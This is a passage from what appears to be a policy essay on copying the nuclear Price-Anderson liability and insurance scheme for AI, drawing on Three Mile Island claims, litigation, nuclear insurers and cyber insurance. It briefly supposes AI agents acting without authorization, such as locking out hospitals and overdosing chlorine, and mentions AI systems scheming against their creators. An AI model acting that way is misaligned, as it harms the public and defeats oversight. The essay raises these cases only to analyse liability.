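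Congress could allow a short appeal to one federal court, limited to whether the agency followed its own criteria. It could also reverse the default, so that an event qualifies if the agency has not decided within 90 days. Developers would then have a reason to hand over their logs promptly. But an overworked agency might strip a developer of its defenses by missing a deadline.

### What the families would still have to prove

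Suppose a man's wife died of a stroke after her ambulance had to drive past the nearest hospital. Without certification, he has to prove that somebody was careless, while the developer and the software company blame each other. If the nearest hospital belongs to a county and had no paper backup, he might also want to sue it, but state law might make the county immune.

If the event is certified and the waivers cover all of these parties, they can no longer make those arguments, and the six states' different deadlines no longer matter. Removing the deadlines helps more here than after a typical reactor accident, where most victims would live in one or two states. But even with certification, the husband must still show that his wife would probably have survived if the ambulance had stopped at the nearest hospital, which depends on how severe her stroke was and how long the detour took.

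The waivers could be too generous to some claimants. A hospital that ignored warnings about the agent could recover its losses in full, because its own carelessness would no longer matter. Its recovery would be reduced only if it failed to limit the damage afterward, for example by refusing to restore a working backup. Congress could avoid this by excluding the losses of any business that chose to use the agent. The U.S. Code's indemnity for university reactors has a comparable exclusion for on-site property that the university uses to run the reactor.

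### A certified event or strict liability for every claim

The main argument for a certified trigger is that ordinary law can handle ordinary accidents. The congressional committee behind the 1966 amendments saw no pressing need for special procedures when nothing exceptional had happened. The argument is stronger for AI than for reactors because people constantly use AI for minor tasks. Strict liability for every claim could expose a developer to suits over any bad answer that cost somebody money. Tran also raises the possibility that developers cannot prevent some unpredictable harms, in which case strict liability might slow the industry without making it much safer.

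The record of the nuclear trigger counts against this approach, though. From 1966 to at least 2021, it did not remove a defense in any case. Trials after Three Mile Island might have been simpler if Congress had made operators strictly liable from the start instead of creating the category of extraordinary nuclear occurrences.

A trigger based on the size of an event also treats people with the same injury differently, depending on how many others were hurt at the same time. If the agent had locked out one hospital instead of 31, the family of a patient who died there would have to prove negligence.

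A utility official told the NRC that lower thresholds for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence would raise premiums and could eventually make insurance unavailable. But nuclear insurers stayed in the market as strict liability spread to almost all states, partly because reactor accidents are rare and the Act limits what insurers can lose. Insurers of a popular AI model would face far more small claims than nuclear insurers do.

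Congress could reduce that number by basing strict liability on the kind of harm instead of the size of the event. For example, strict liability could cover death, injury and property damage caused by an AI agent's unauthorized action in a hospital, power grid or water system. A judge could apply this rule whether one patient was harmed or thousands, without waiting for an official to add up the losses. Purely financial harm, such as losses from bad advice, would stay under ordinary law.

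The drawback is that courts in six states might disagree about whether the same agent had acted without authorization, whereas a certifier would decide that once for everyone. Congress could get much the same result by sending all claims from one event to a single federal court, as it did for nuclear accidents in 1988.

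## How victims were compensated after Three Mile Island

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to more claims than any other in the history of the Price-Anderson Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. Insurers paid evacuated families within days and settled with local businesses within three years. About 2,000 people who blamed the radiation for their tumors spent far longer in court and lost.

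### Emergency payments

The accident began on March 28, and representatives of the insurance pools reached Harrisburg the next day. On March 30 Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and families with preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. The insurers opened an office on March 31 and advertised it in local newspapers. The American Nuclear Society's background paper *The Price-Anderson Act* reports that the office paid out almost $12,000 on its first day. By April 2 the insurers had advanced money to 2,400 people, and daily payments peaked at $167,286 on April 9.

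The insurers could work this fast because they asked for little proof. They paid set daily amounts, such as $50 for one person in a motel and $90 for a couple with one child. They advanced enough money for five days and later paid for six more. They asked families to return any unspent money, and families returned several thousand dollars, according to the NRC.

By June 21 the insurers had paid 3,142 evacuation claims totaling $1,205,981, an average of about $384. The American Nuclear Society's final totals are 3,170 claimants and about $1.2 million. The insurers also invited the families they had paid to claim for lost wages, and 636 people received a total of just over $92,000.

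Families could take this money and still sue. According to a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979), the 1966 amendments had authorized emergency payments without requiring a release, which is a signed promise to give up further claims. The insurers could also pay before the commission decided whether the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, a finding it eventually declined to make.

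However, the insurers at first paid only households that the governor had advised to leave. They turned down another 513 evacuation claims, though they later found that several of these claimants qualified. Many other residents had left on their own initiative. By late June, 65 businesses had claimed for lost income, including hotels with canceled bookings and a performer who wanted $150 for a canceled magic show. The insurers had paid none of these claims, partly because a federal magistrate had asked them in May to hold off while the lawsuits proceeded.

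### The 1981 settlement and the $71 million total

Residents and businesses filed class actions, several of which sought $560 million, the liability cap at the time. In September 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $25 million into a court-managed fund. Of this, $20 million was for the economic losses of people and businesses within 25 miles of the plant, and $5 million for a public health fund. *Three Mile Island Litigation*, a page by Berger Montague, the law firm that led the case, gives the same total and year. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, also recorded that the defendants had settled the non-injury claims from within 25 miles.

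The chronology in *TMI-2*, by Three Mile Island Alert, a local group critical of the plant, dates the fund to February 1981 instead and puts the number of claims at over 15,000. If that number is right, the average payment was at most about $1,300. In 1986 the group joined local politicians in asking a federal court to remove the health fund's administrators, alleging nepotism and poor communication with residents, but the court refused.

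Some people with injury claims also received money. In February 1985 a county judge approved settlements worth $3.3 million in 19 cases, including $1,095,000 for a five-year-old boy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*. By then the insurers had settled about 250 other claims. Some later accounts omit these payments. InsuranceNewsNet's *In Quake’s Wake, Revelations About Nuclear Insurance* reports that none of the insurers' money went to injuries because the accident caused none. The 1985 settlements show that insurers did pay injury claims, but they don't prove that the accident caused injuries, since defendants sometimes settle cases they expect to win.

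The insurers spent about $71 million in total, according to the NRC. The Congressional Research Service calls the whole sum "damage payments", but the NRC's figure includes the cost of litigation. The American Nuclear Society divides the total through 1997 into $42 million of settlements and $28 million of expenses, so about 60% went to claimants. The total, including expenses, was about half of the $140 million of primary insurance on the plant.

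### The injury cases

People who said radiation from the accident had made them ill spent years in disputes over which court would hear their claims. Some sued in the early 1980s, and the defendants moved the cases filed in state court to federal court. The Third Circuit ruled in 1984 and 1986 that the Price-Anderson Act gave federal courts no authority over such claims, so the cases went back to state court. In 1988 Congress created a federal claim that also covered past accidents, and the defendants moved the cases to federal court again. Almost ten years after the accident, no court had yet considered whether radiation had hurt anyone.

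The defendants next argued that they had met their duty of care. The plaintiffs wanted the court to apply a federal rule requiring operators to keep releases "as low as is reasonably achievable". In its 1995 opinion, the Third Circuit instead adopted fixed federal limits, including a maximum dose of 0.5 rem a year for a member of the public. Fixed limits are easier for a company to follow because it can check them in advance, whereas a jury might disagree with the company about what was reasonable.

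Each plaintiff then had to prove that the plant had released more radiation than federal limits allowed, that some of it had reached them, that they were ill, and that the radiation was the cause. They did not have to prove that their own dose had exceeded the limit. The defendants had already admitted that radiation at the plant's boundary exceeded the limits, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1995) summarizes the ruling as finding that the defendants had violated their duty to the public. The plaintiffs had therefore largely won on fault, and the rest of the litigation was about causation.

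The most detailed account of that dispute is in the Third Circuit's *In re TMI Litigation* (1999). The two sides chose ten plaintiffs as test cases. Each argued that they had received at least 10 rem of radiation, a hundred times the highest dose the defendants thought anyone near the plant had received. To explain why no instrument had detected such doses, the plaintiffs proposed that a hydrogen explosion had blown out a dense, narrow plume of radioactive gas that passed between the monitors.

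The plaintiffs' evidence for their blowout theory was poor. The expert who had developed the theory left the defense lawyers a voicemail withdrawing his testimony. His replacement, the nuclear engineer David Lochbaum, thought that the plant had released a great deal of gas but said he did not believe there was evidence of a blowout. Another expert, Charles Armentrout, relied on measurements of local soil from 1994 and 1995. He assumed that radioactivity fell between the two years because reactor material was decaying, and he used the decline to estimate the level in 1979. By this method, a sample with 1.2 picocuries per gram in 1995 would have had 320,000 in 1979. An outside laboratory found that nearly all the radioactivity in the soil was natural, but Armentrout did not revise his estimate. A botanist tried to estimate the doses from damage to trees.

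Federal judges must exclude expert testimony that is not based on reliable methods. They consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, its error rate and whether other scientists accept it. In 1996 Judge Sylvia Rambo excluded most of the plaintiffs' evidence about how much radiation they had received. Without it, the ten test plaintiffs could not prove that radiation had caused their illnesses, and Rambo gave judgment against them and the roughly 1,990 others.

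The Third Circuit upheld the judgment against the ten test plaintiffs in 1999 but reversed it for everyone else. The court held that Rambo had combined the cases for convenience and could not use that to take away the claims of people who had played no part in the test cases. It also disagreed with Rambo's view that no plaintiff could prove causation with a dose below 10 rem, because scientists assume that even a very small dose carries some risk of cancer. CBS News reported that the Supreme Court turned down the ten plaintiffs' appeal.

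The other plaintiffs still lost. Rambo's court entered judgment against them again, and the Third Circuit ruled on their appeal on December 3, 2002. Their lawyer Lee Swartz said there was "nothing more that can be done", according to the Associated Press article *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say*. None of the roughly 2,000 cases had reached a jury.

A low dose of radiation makes causation nearly impossible to prove, even if the radiation did cause some cancers. Suppose 1,000 people in an area would have developed cancer anyway, and a release of radiation adds 50 cases. Doctors cannot tell which 50 cases the radiation caused, so each of the 1,050 patients has about a 5 percent chance of being among them. Civil courts generally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 1,050 patients would lose and the operator would pay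 nothing for the 50 cancers it caused.

The official estimates for Three Mile Island were much lower than the figures in this example. A group of federal scientists projected 0.7 additional fatal cancers among the roughly two million people living in the area. If that estimate is right, nearly all the plaintiffs had fallen ill for other reasons, and the courts reached the correct result, though very slowly.

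### Why people disagree about the outcome

The American Nuclear Society calls the accident "a good example" of how the Act works. In a 2021 letter to Congress that accompanied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the NRC's chairman said the Act provides for the "prompt and equitable resolution" of claims. Claims were resolved promptly for families who needed a motel in April 1979, but some lawsuits did not end until more than twenty years later.

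Critics say the courts denied injured people a trial. The ten test plaintiffs argued that Rambo had wrongly barred most of their experts. They also relied on a 1984 review by the public health fund created by the 1981 settlement, which found serious flaws in the official estimates of individual residents' radiation doses. The soil evidence deserved to be rejected, and a jury would have learned little from it. But the plaintiffs had few ways to get better evidence. Armentrout measured the soil fifteen years after the accident, and the botanist became involved after eight. By then, the radioactive xenon that made up most of the release had decayed.

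The defendants, by contrast, could point to records from the time of the accident. Computers and paper charts inside the plant had logged events minute by minute, and monitors had measured what went up the ventilation stack. Most of these records came from the company the residents were suing, but they were more credible because others had taken measurements too. Pennsylvania had its own instruments in the area, government agencies collected thousands of samples of milk, water, soil and food, and more than 700 residents had free whole-body scans.

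Three Mile Island is good evidence that insurers can quickly pay a few thousand people for small losses that are easy to see. It provides no evidence about the Act's later layers of funding, because the claims never exceeded the primary insurance. In 1979 those layers were $335 million from the industry pool and $85 million of federal indemnity. The courts also never had to ration money among claimants, as they might have to after a larger accident. Today a federal judge must approve a plan for whom to pay first before payouts can exceed 15 percent of the available funds. The Congressional Research Service notes that reactor owners would pay their share in yearly installments, capped at about $2.3 billion for the whole industry. At that rate the full pool of $15 billion would take more than six years to arrive.

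Insurers have since prepared for a bigger evacuation. *Making Victims Whole* (Lerner 2014) reports that they expect to take claims by phone and internet within 24 hours and open claims centers within 48 to 72 hours. American Nuclear Insurers (2019) expects to help evacuees within one to three days with food, lodging, travel, lost wages and emergency medical treatment. No American accident has tested these plans on a whole city.

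### Paying victims of an AI accident

The emergency payments would be the easiest part to copy for AI. If an AI agent put too much chlorine into several cities' water, as in the earlier example, an insurer could pay every household on the affected supply a set amount per day for bottled water or a motel, and leave the dispute over the cause for later. In 1979, though, the insurers knew that their policy covered every company the victims might sue. After an AI accident, the developer, the firm that fine-tuned the model and the water company might have three different insurers, each with a reason to let another pay first. A law could name one insurer to make the emergency payments and let it recover the money from the others afterward.

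Deciding who qualifies would also be harder if the losses were spread across the country. The insurers at Three Mile Island could use a five-mile radius around the plant. If a faulty AI agent corrupted the payrolls of thousands of small firms, the insurer would need a list of the firms that used it and their employees. The total cost could be much greater. A million payments at the 1979 average of $384 would come to $384 million, more than the roughly $300 million of insurance that OpenAI reportedly carries.

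The injury cases suggest that AI victims could have even more trouble proving causation. In both the chlorine example and the earlier hospital example, only the companies involved would hold the logs that could show the cause. A victim who sued two years later might find that the companies had deleted them.

If the logs survived, however, experts could rerun the accident, which was impossible at Three Mile Island. Suppose they give the criminal's email 1,000 times to a saved copy of the fine-tuned model and 1,000 times to the original. The fine-tuned model raises the chlorine to a dangerous level in 300 runs, and the original does so in only five. That would be strong evidence that the fine-tuning was largely to blame. Judges would probably find this test more reliable than the soil samples, because the other side could repeat it and measure how often the result differed.

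For this to work, a legal duty to keep logs would also have to cover the exact version of the model, its settings and the messages it received. The duty would have to last at least as long as victims have to sue. The logs would contain customers' private data, so a court might have to control who could see them. Congress could also require courts to presume that a company's system caused the harm if the company failed to keep its logs, unless the company proved otherwise. The presumption should apply to whichever company was supposed to keep the missing logs, since a developer may have no access to records on a customer's servers.

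Better records would not help with harm that has many other possible causes. If a model's poor medical advice raised the number of strokes among its users from 1,000 to 1,050, there would be about a 5 percent chance that the advice had caused any given patient's stroke, as with the cancer patients in the earlier example. A patient's log might show that the advice was wrong, but not that it caused the stroke. One solution would be to pay every patient 5 percent of their losses. The developer would then pay roughly the right total, but about 95 percent of the money would go to people whose strokes the advice had not caused.

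## Compulsory insurance and insurers as safety inspectors

By 1980, the insurers that had paid evacuated families around Three Mile Island were also inspecting nuclear plants. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Supporters of compulsory AI insurance hope that insurers would watch frontier developers in the same way, without Congress having to write detailed safety rules.

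### How insurers share and price the nuclear risk

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only source of nuclear liability insurance in the United States, according to the NRC. It is an association of insurance companies, each of which agrees to pay a fixed share of any loss and receives a similar share of the premiums. A company with a 4 percent share of a $500 million policy could lose no more than $20 million on it, and would not have to cover for a member that failed to pay.

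ANI had 23 members in 2019, down from 58 in 1998, according to the report that Hanson approved. ANI supplied much of that report's material on insurance. Several members left after September 11 because ANI's policies cover terrorism, and another left after the Fukushima accident. The remaining members kept 66 percent of the risk in 2019, up from 31 percent in 1998, and passed the rest to other insurers. Membership is voluntary, so the system depends on insurers wanting to sell the cover that licensees must buy. If an AI law copied only the requirement to buy insurance, developers might find no insurer willing to sell it.

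ANI's underwriters set premiums mainly by judgment because they have so few past losses to go on. They consider each reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating record. Size and location usually matter most, so a large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside. ANI also compares each reactor's record with those of the others it insures and applies a surcharge or discount. Trout reports that the premium depends partly on an "Engineering Rating Factor", which ANI determines during its inspections.

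In 2025 a site with one reactor paid an annual premium of about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, and the average for all sites was about $1.5 million. If we ignore expenses and investment income, $1.1 million a year would be enough to cover claims if such a site used up its full cover about once every 450 years.

Operators eventually get much of this money back. ANI puts about 75 percent of each premium into a reserve that it can use only for claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years it refunds part of the reserve, and the amount depends on claims across the whole industry. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve premiums from 2008, but it refunded only 21.5 percent of those from 1989. At the 2008 rate, a site that paid $1.1 million would get back about $770,000, though the insurers would keep the investment income from those ten years.

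The refund gives each operator only a weak reason to be careful, because all the operators share the savings from an avoided claim. If a plant avoided a $10 million claim and ANI divided the savings equally among the 58 reactor sites it insured in 2019, each site would receive about $170,000 after ten years. The engineering factor rewards the individual plant, but even a 20 percent discount on a $1.1 million premium would be worth only $220,000 a year. ANI probably has more influence as the only seller of liability insurance. An operator needs that insurance to keep its licence, so it can hardly ignore ANI's advice.

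That advice comes from engineers and from health physicists, who specialize in radiation exposure. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering*, they examine reactor operations, planned changes to plants, emergency preparations, radioactive releases and worker protection. They recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes these inspections as independent of the NRC's, although the engineers talk to the other inspectors to avoid duplicating work.

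The inspections covered more than the risk of meltdowns. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that ANI had begun to see claims over routine workplace exposure as an increasingly realistic source of losses. A later ANI paper, *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*, describes the assessment process as mainly qualitative because the risk is "dynamic and nonactuarial", meaning that it changes and past claims do not predict it.

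### The owners' insurer and the industry's inspectorate

ANI's policies cover harm to the public but not damage to the plant itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC began requiring licensees to carry insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged site, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the plant operators, currently sells this insurance.

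NEIL can charge its members up to ten times their annual premium if it runs short of money. According to the credit rating agency AM Best, it has never done so. NEIL employs nuclear engineers to help plants prevent losses. In a presentation to reactor developers, NEIL (2020) said that each plant should pose about the same risk. That aim suits a mutual, because the owners of safer plants would otherwise subsidize the owners of riskier ones.

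Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) and American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) also share each other's losses. NEIL took on about 27 percent of ANI's liability risk in 2019, and ANI reinsures NEIL's property cover. Both therefore have an interest in preventing accidents that would damage a plant and its surroundings.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a nonprofit that the industry founded after Three Mile Island. Its staff inspect and grade plants, recommend changes and spread good practices among operators. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, chief executives see a ranking of the best and worst performers at a closed session once a year. Insurance adds financial pressure. Trout reports that an operator must belong to INPO to buy insurance from NEIL, and that NEIL uses INPO's inspections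 when it sets premiums.

Operators accepted this scrutiny because they had come to see themselves as "hostages of each other". An accident at one company's plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Joseph Rees's book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes a transformation in safety standards, operations and management after 1979 and the "surprising success" of self-regulation. In one case that Trout takes from the book, INPO brought down the chief executive and chief operating officer of a plant owner by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

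A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep quiet about one another's failings. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. AI developers who graded one another in private would likewise want to stop a careless rival from causing an accident, but they might also prefer that the public never heard about the carelessness.

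### Did the insurers make reactors safer?

*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (Gudgel, 2023) found a relationship between insurance premiums and key measures of nuclear safety. Gudgel's earlier dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), also examined pollution and hospital cybersecurity, and concluded that insurance can make firms with new technologies safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit.

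It is hard to know how much insurers contributed to the improvement in plant safety. Insurers charge less for plants they consider safe, so premiums and safety would be related even if insurers had no influence on the plants. The NRC also reformed how it worked after 1979, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* attributes part of the improvement to those reforms. Every American plant had the same regulator, the same inspectorate and the same two insurers, so researchers cannot compare these plants with otherwise similar ones that lacked one of the three.

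INPO's power also depends partly on the regulator. Its leak to the NRC was effective because the NRC can take away an operator's licence. Some scholars whom Trout cites think the threat of stricter regulation keeps the industry policing itself. INPO and the NRC also work closely together, and they jointly prepared *The United States of America Eighth National Report* (2019), an official account of nuclear safety for other countries. The evidence supports private inspection alongside a strong regulator much more than it supports using insurers in place of one.

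Another difficulty is that ANI insured Three Mile Island when the accident happened. Trout accepts that skeptics have a point, although nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without ANI. He suggests that mutuals such as NEIL prevent accidents better than ordinary insurers such as ANI. That may be right, since the owners of a mutual pay for each other's mistakes. But NEIL and INPO both began after the accident had frightened the whole industry, and fear alone might have made operators more careful for a while.

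### When insurance reduces harm

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard, but only if the company was taking too little care to begin with and the insurer increases that care by more than the coverage reduces it.

Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on preventing catastrophes but spends only $40 million. After buying insurance, it cuts this to $30 million. If the insurer then refuses to renew the policy until the developer spends $70 million, the public is better off than it would have been without insurance. If the developer had been spending $95 million from the start, the insurer could have improved safety only slightly and might have reduced it.

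Trout thinks frontier developers meet the first condition. They are racing for market share, and they bear the full cost of safety research while their rivals share the benefits. They may expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. Their founders tend to be optimists who have never lived through a major accident in their industry.

Whether insurers would correct this depends on what they cover. They make the most effort when a single large policy could cost them a great deal. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. The specialist AI policies now on sale have limits of only $25 million to $50 million. An insurer covering small, frequent losses can sell cheap policies and adjust its prices as claims come in, but one covering a possible catastrophe has to study the danger in advance or stay out of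 the market.

Research on pollution insurance fits this account. The studies that Trout reviews found that insurance reduced severe accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but did little to reduce frequent, minor pollution and sometimes made it worse. These studies are better evidence for the general theory than the nuclear record because they cover more companies and accidents, although a storage tank is much simpler to inspect than an AI model.

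Competition can discourage insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to make its customers safer, a competitor can offer those customers a lower price because it didn't pay for the work. A sole insurer doesn't have this problem, and it can spread the cost of safety research across the whole industry. But Trout warns that a sole insurer might do less research under a negligence rule. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that discovered a better precaution could make its own customers look negligent for not using it yet. Strict liability removes this disincentive because the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the customer was negligent.

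### A narrow mandate

Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance only for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures, would cover a few major developers. Everyday failures would stay outside the mandate because customers already punish companies whose products work badly.

The law would also ban pure captives. A captive is an insurance company owned by the business it insures, and large companies such as Google and Microsoft already use them. If Google paid its premiums to a captive and then caused a $5 billion loss, Google's corporate group would still bear the loss, and nobody outside the group would have inspected anything. The captive would also do nothing about safety problems shared across the industry.

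The ban is harder to justify for rich companies. Google can already pay for a very large accident, and using a captive keeps its own money at stake. Outside insurance would create moral hazard by moving some of the loss to others. For the richest developers, the case for the mandate therefore depends on the race for market share and the other distortions, and on whether an outside insurer can correct them. The case is simpler for startups that could not pay for such an accident.

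If the developers formed a mutual voluntarily, they might need only the government's approval. According to Trout, federal law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, though the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. If the developers refused to form one, Congress could require them to buy catastrophe cover and push insurers to sell it through a joint association like ANI. He expects this to be more expensive and more adversarial than a voluntary mutual.

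A mutual of this kind would be a poor way to spread risk. If six developers shared a $12 billion loss equally, each would owe $2 billion. Trout accepts that pooling does not work very well for rare and severe losses. He wants the arrangement so that members will inspect one another.

Inspection would also be more contentious than it was among nuclear operators. Most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by showing another utility how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and would not want rivals to see their unreleased models. The mutual's engineers would have to keep what they learned secret from the companies that employed them. Trout sees the beginnings of an AI inspectorate in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but thinks it is still very far from being one.

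### The evidence from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would act as safety inspectors. They argue from the history of cyber insurance that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout, replying to them in a 2026 article, agrees with several of their criticisms.

For years cyber insurers relied on long annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. Hackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Worse, some insurers responded to attacks by supplying lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report on what had gone wrong could later become evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer from a lawsuit but kept the company from learning how to prevent the next attack.

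Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have largely agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Laws that require companies to disclose breaches have left those companies with less to hide. He supports similar transparency for AI, including California's law requiring major developers to report their safeguards. He would also make developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, so that they would gain nothing by hiding evidence of carelessness.

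Strict liability would not completely remove an insurer's temptation to hide evidence. A developer could still argue that its model had not caused the harm, as in the example of the criminal who used a model to attack a hospital. The insurer would then have a reason to hide evidence about causation instead of carelessness.

In an earlier paper, Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, who coauthored the essay on insurance and AI law, criticized the wider idea that insurers act as regulators. They gave examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged customers to complete checklists that didn't make them safer. They also argued that a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, just gives the customer less insurance and is not a form of regulation by the insurer. Trout accepts part of this criticism but thinks even a small deductible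 can change behavior out of proportion to its size.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. According to Trout, Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses effectively, and he proposes a specialist insurer. The cyber market has many competing insurers, and most of their policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes. Trout's own theory predicts that insurers will do little under those conditions. The cyber evidence therefore gives strong reason to doubt that the AI policies now on sale will make anyone much safer, but it is weaker evidence against a mandate designed to avoid those conditions. By the same reasoning, the recent improvements in cyber insurance are weak evidence that insurers could prevent an AI catastrophe.

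### What an AI insurer could inspect

Some of the things that ANI examines have rough equivalents at a frontier developer.

| What ANI considers | A possible equivalent for AI | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor size | The number of users and the computing power that serves them | A small company could have a very dangerous model |
| Location | Use of the model in hospitals, banks or power grids | The developer may not know what its customers do with the model |
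| Containment | Security around the weights, and limits on what agents can access | Neither helps after a thief has copied the weights |
| Operating record | Past incidents and how quickly the developer fixed the cause | A new model may fail in new ways |
| Emergency preparations | Drills for shutting down a model and warning its customers | The developer cannot shut down copies that it does not control |

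An AI insurer would have a large advantage over a nuclear insurer, because testers can attack an AI model thousands of times at little cost, whereas nobody can test a working reactor by trying to make it melt down. Trout argues that this makes data easier to obtain for AI than it was for the first nuclear plants, and that complaints about the missing record of losses are "distracting and misleading". ANI has sold nuclear cover for nearly seventy years with too few claims to calculate a price from, which supports him up to a point.

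ANI, however, insured plants that changed little from one year to the next. An AI developer might replace its main model within months of an inspection, and the new one might be able to do things the inspector never thought to test. Even thorough tests of the current model would not reveal how likely a catastrophe is, because that also depends on who uses the model and what they attempt.

Trout expects AI insurers to have less trouble than cyber insurers with opponents who adapt to their defenses, at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators. That is a large exception for catastrophic risks, because the disasters he thinks the insurance should cover include bioterrorism and loss of control over AI systems, and in both cases somebody or something might be actively trying to get around the safeguards. In his longer 2025 paper, he acknowledges that deliberate misuse and crime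 pose significant extra difficulties for insurers.

Trout also has some historical evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents would happen about once in every 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), compared with one in 20,000 in the latest government report at the time. He thinks the insurers' estimate was about right. But if "serious" means an accident like Three Mile Island, American reactors have not had another in the more than 4,000 reactor-years since. The insurers may have been right about the plants of the 1970s, which later became safer, but one accident is too little evidence to tell.

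Trout thinks an insurer that could not tell a careful developer from a careless one could still do some good by basing premiums on the size of the company and how widely customers used its models. Developers would then pay more as they expanded, which might slow the race between them. But two companies of the same size would pay the same premium even if only one had secured its model weights properly, and that company would be at a disadvantage because it had also paid for the security.

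Inspecting the company may therefore be more useful than inspecting the model. A developer's security procedures, the power of its safety staff to delay a release and the time it takes to fix a known fault all change more slowly than the technology. After 1979, the nuclear industry likewise reformed the professional habits of its managers and operators as well as its equipment. An AI insurer could check whether a developer follows its own release rules without predicting everything the next model will do.

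The insurer could also require the developer to submit each major new model for testing before release. The developer might lose customers if testing delayed a release by even a few weeks. If the insurer were a mutual, those customers might go to its other members, who could then have an interest in finding reasons for delay. The testers would need protection from pressure by both the developer and the other members. Their refusal to approve a model would also do little to prevent its release if the developer could legally release it without insurance.

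## Charging every developer after an accident

When damages from a reactor accident exceed the primary insurance, every reactor owner owes the same amount per reactor, regardless of whose plant had the accident. This retrospective assessment appeals to people who want an AI version of the Act because it can raise a large sum without anyone setting most of the money aside beforehand, and because it gives each company a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear pool is large because owners can be charged for 95 reactors, and only a handful of companies train frontier models.

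### How the charge works

Legally, the assessment is an insurance premium due after the accident. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, owners can owe it as soon as damages exceed the primary insurance or appear likely to, so collection can begin before the courts decide every claim. Each reactor's charge is an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million. In the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* also limits the charge to $24,714,000 in any one year.

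Suppose an accident costs $3 billion. Insurance pays the first $500 million, which leaves $2.5 billion for 95 reactors, or about $26.3 million each. The owners pay $24.7 million per reactor in the first year and the remaining $1.6 million in the second, so victims wait very little. After an accident that used the whole $15 billion pool, each owner would make six full annual payments and a smaller seventh.

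The Act provides a way to avoid this delay. If the annual limit leaves too little money for valid claims, the NRC must ask Congress for an advance, or borrow from the Treasury if Congress has approved the borrowing. The owners repay the advance with interest through later assessments. Early payments to victims would therefore depend on a vote in Congress.

The surcharge of up to 5 percent can go toward damages as well as legal costs. A court can approve legal costs only if they are reasonable and the party litigated in good faith, without frivolous arguments or attempts to delay a settlement. With the surcharge, an owner can owe at most $165.9 million per reactor.

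A second accident would bring a second set of charges. If it happened in the same calendar year, the NRC could let owners pay less that year and the rest later, with interest. The NRC can do the same for a company with several reactors if paying in full would cause undue hardship to the company or its customers.

### Proof of payment and default

Because most of the money stays with the owners until an accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires them to show every year that they could pay. An owner can provide a bond or a bank's letter of credit, arrange a standing loan, or put government securities in escrow. It can also submit certified accounts showing that it could pay from cash flow or reserves within three months. Most owners rely on cash flow, according to a June 2021 draft of the NRC's report to Congress.

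The draft also used eight owners' 2018 accounts to test whether they could afford charges of $5 million to $150 million per reactor in a single year. All except FirstEnergy could have paid $50 million per reactor, more than twice the annual limit at the time, from cash flow. The staff considered $150 million unacceptable for all eight because of its effect on their wider finances.

Pacific Gas and Electric passed the cash-flow test even though it had lost $6.8 billion in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Cash flow is therefore weak evidence that a company will be able to pay several years later. It would be even weaker evidence for an AI startup that depends on new money from investors.

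Ownership structure creates another risk. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a review by Congress's auditors, describes a concern that limited liability companies owned more and more plants. Such a company can own a reactor and little else, while its parent's other assets stay out of reach. An AI developer could likewise train and sell its most dangerous model through a subsidiary with little money.

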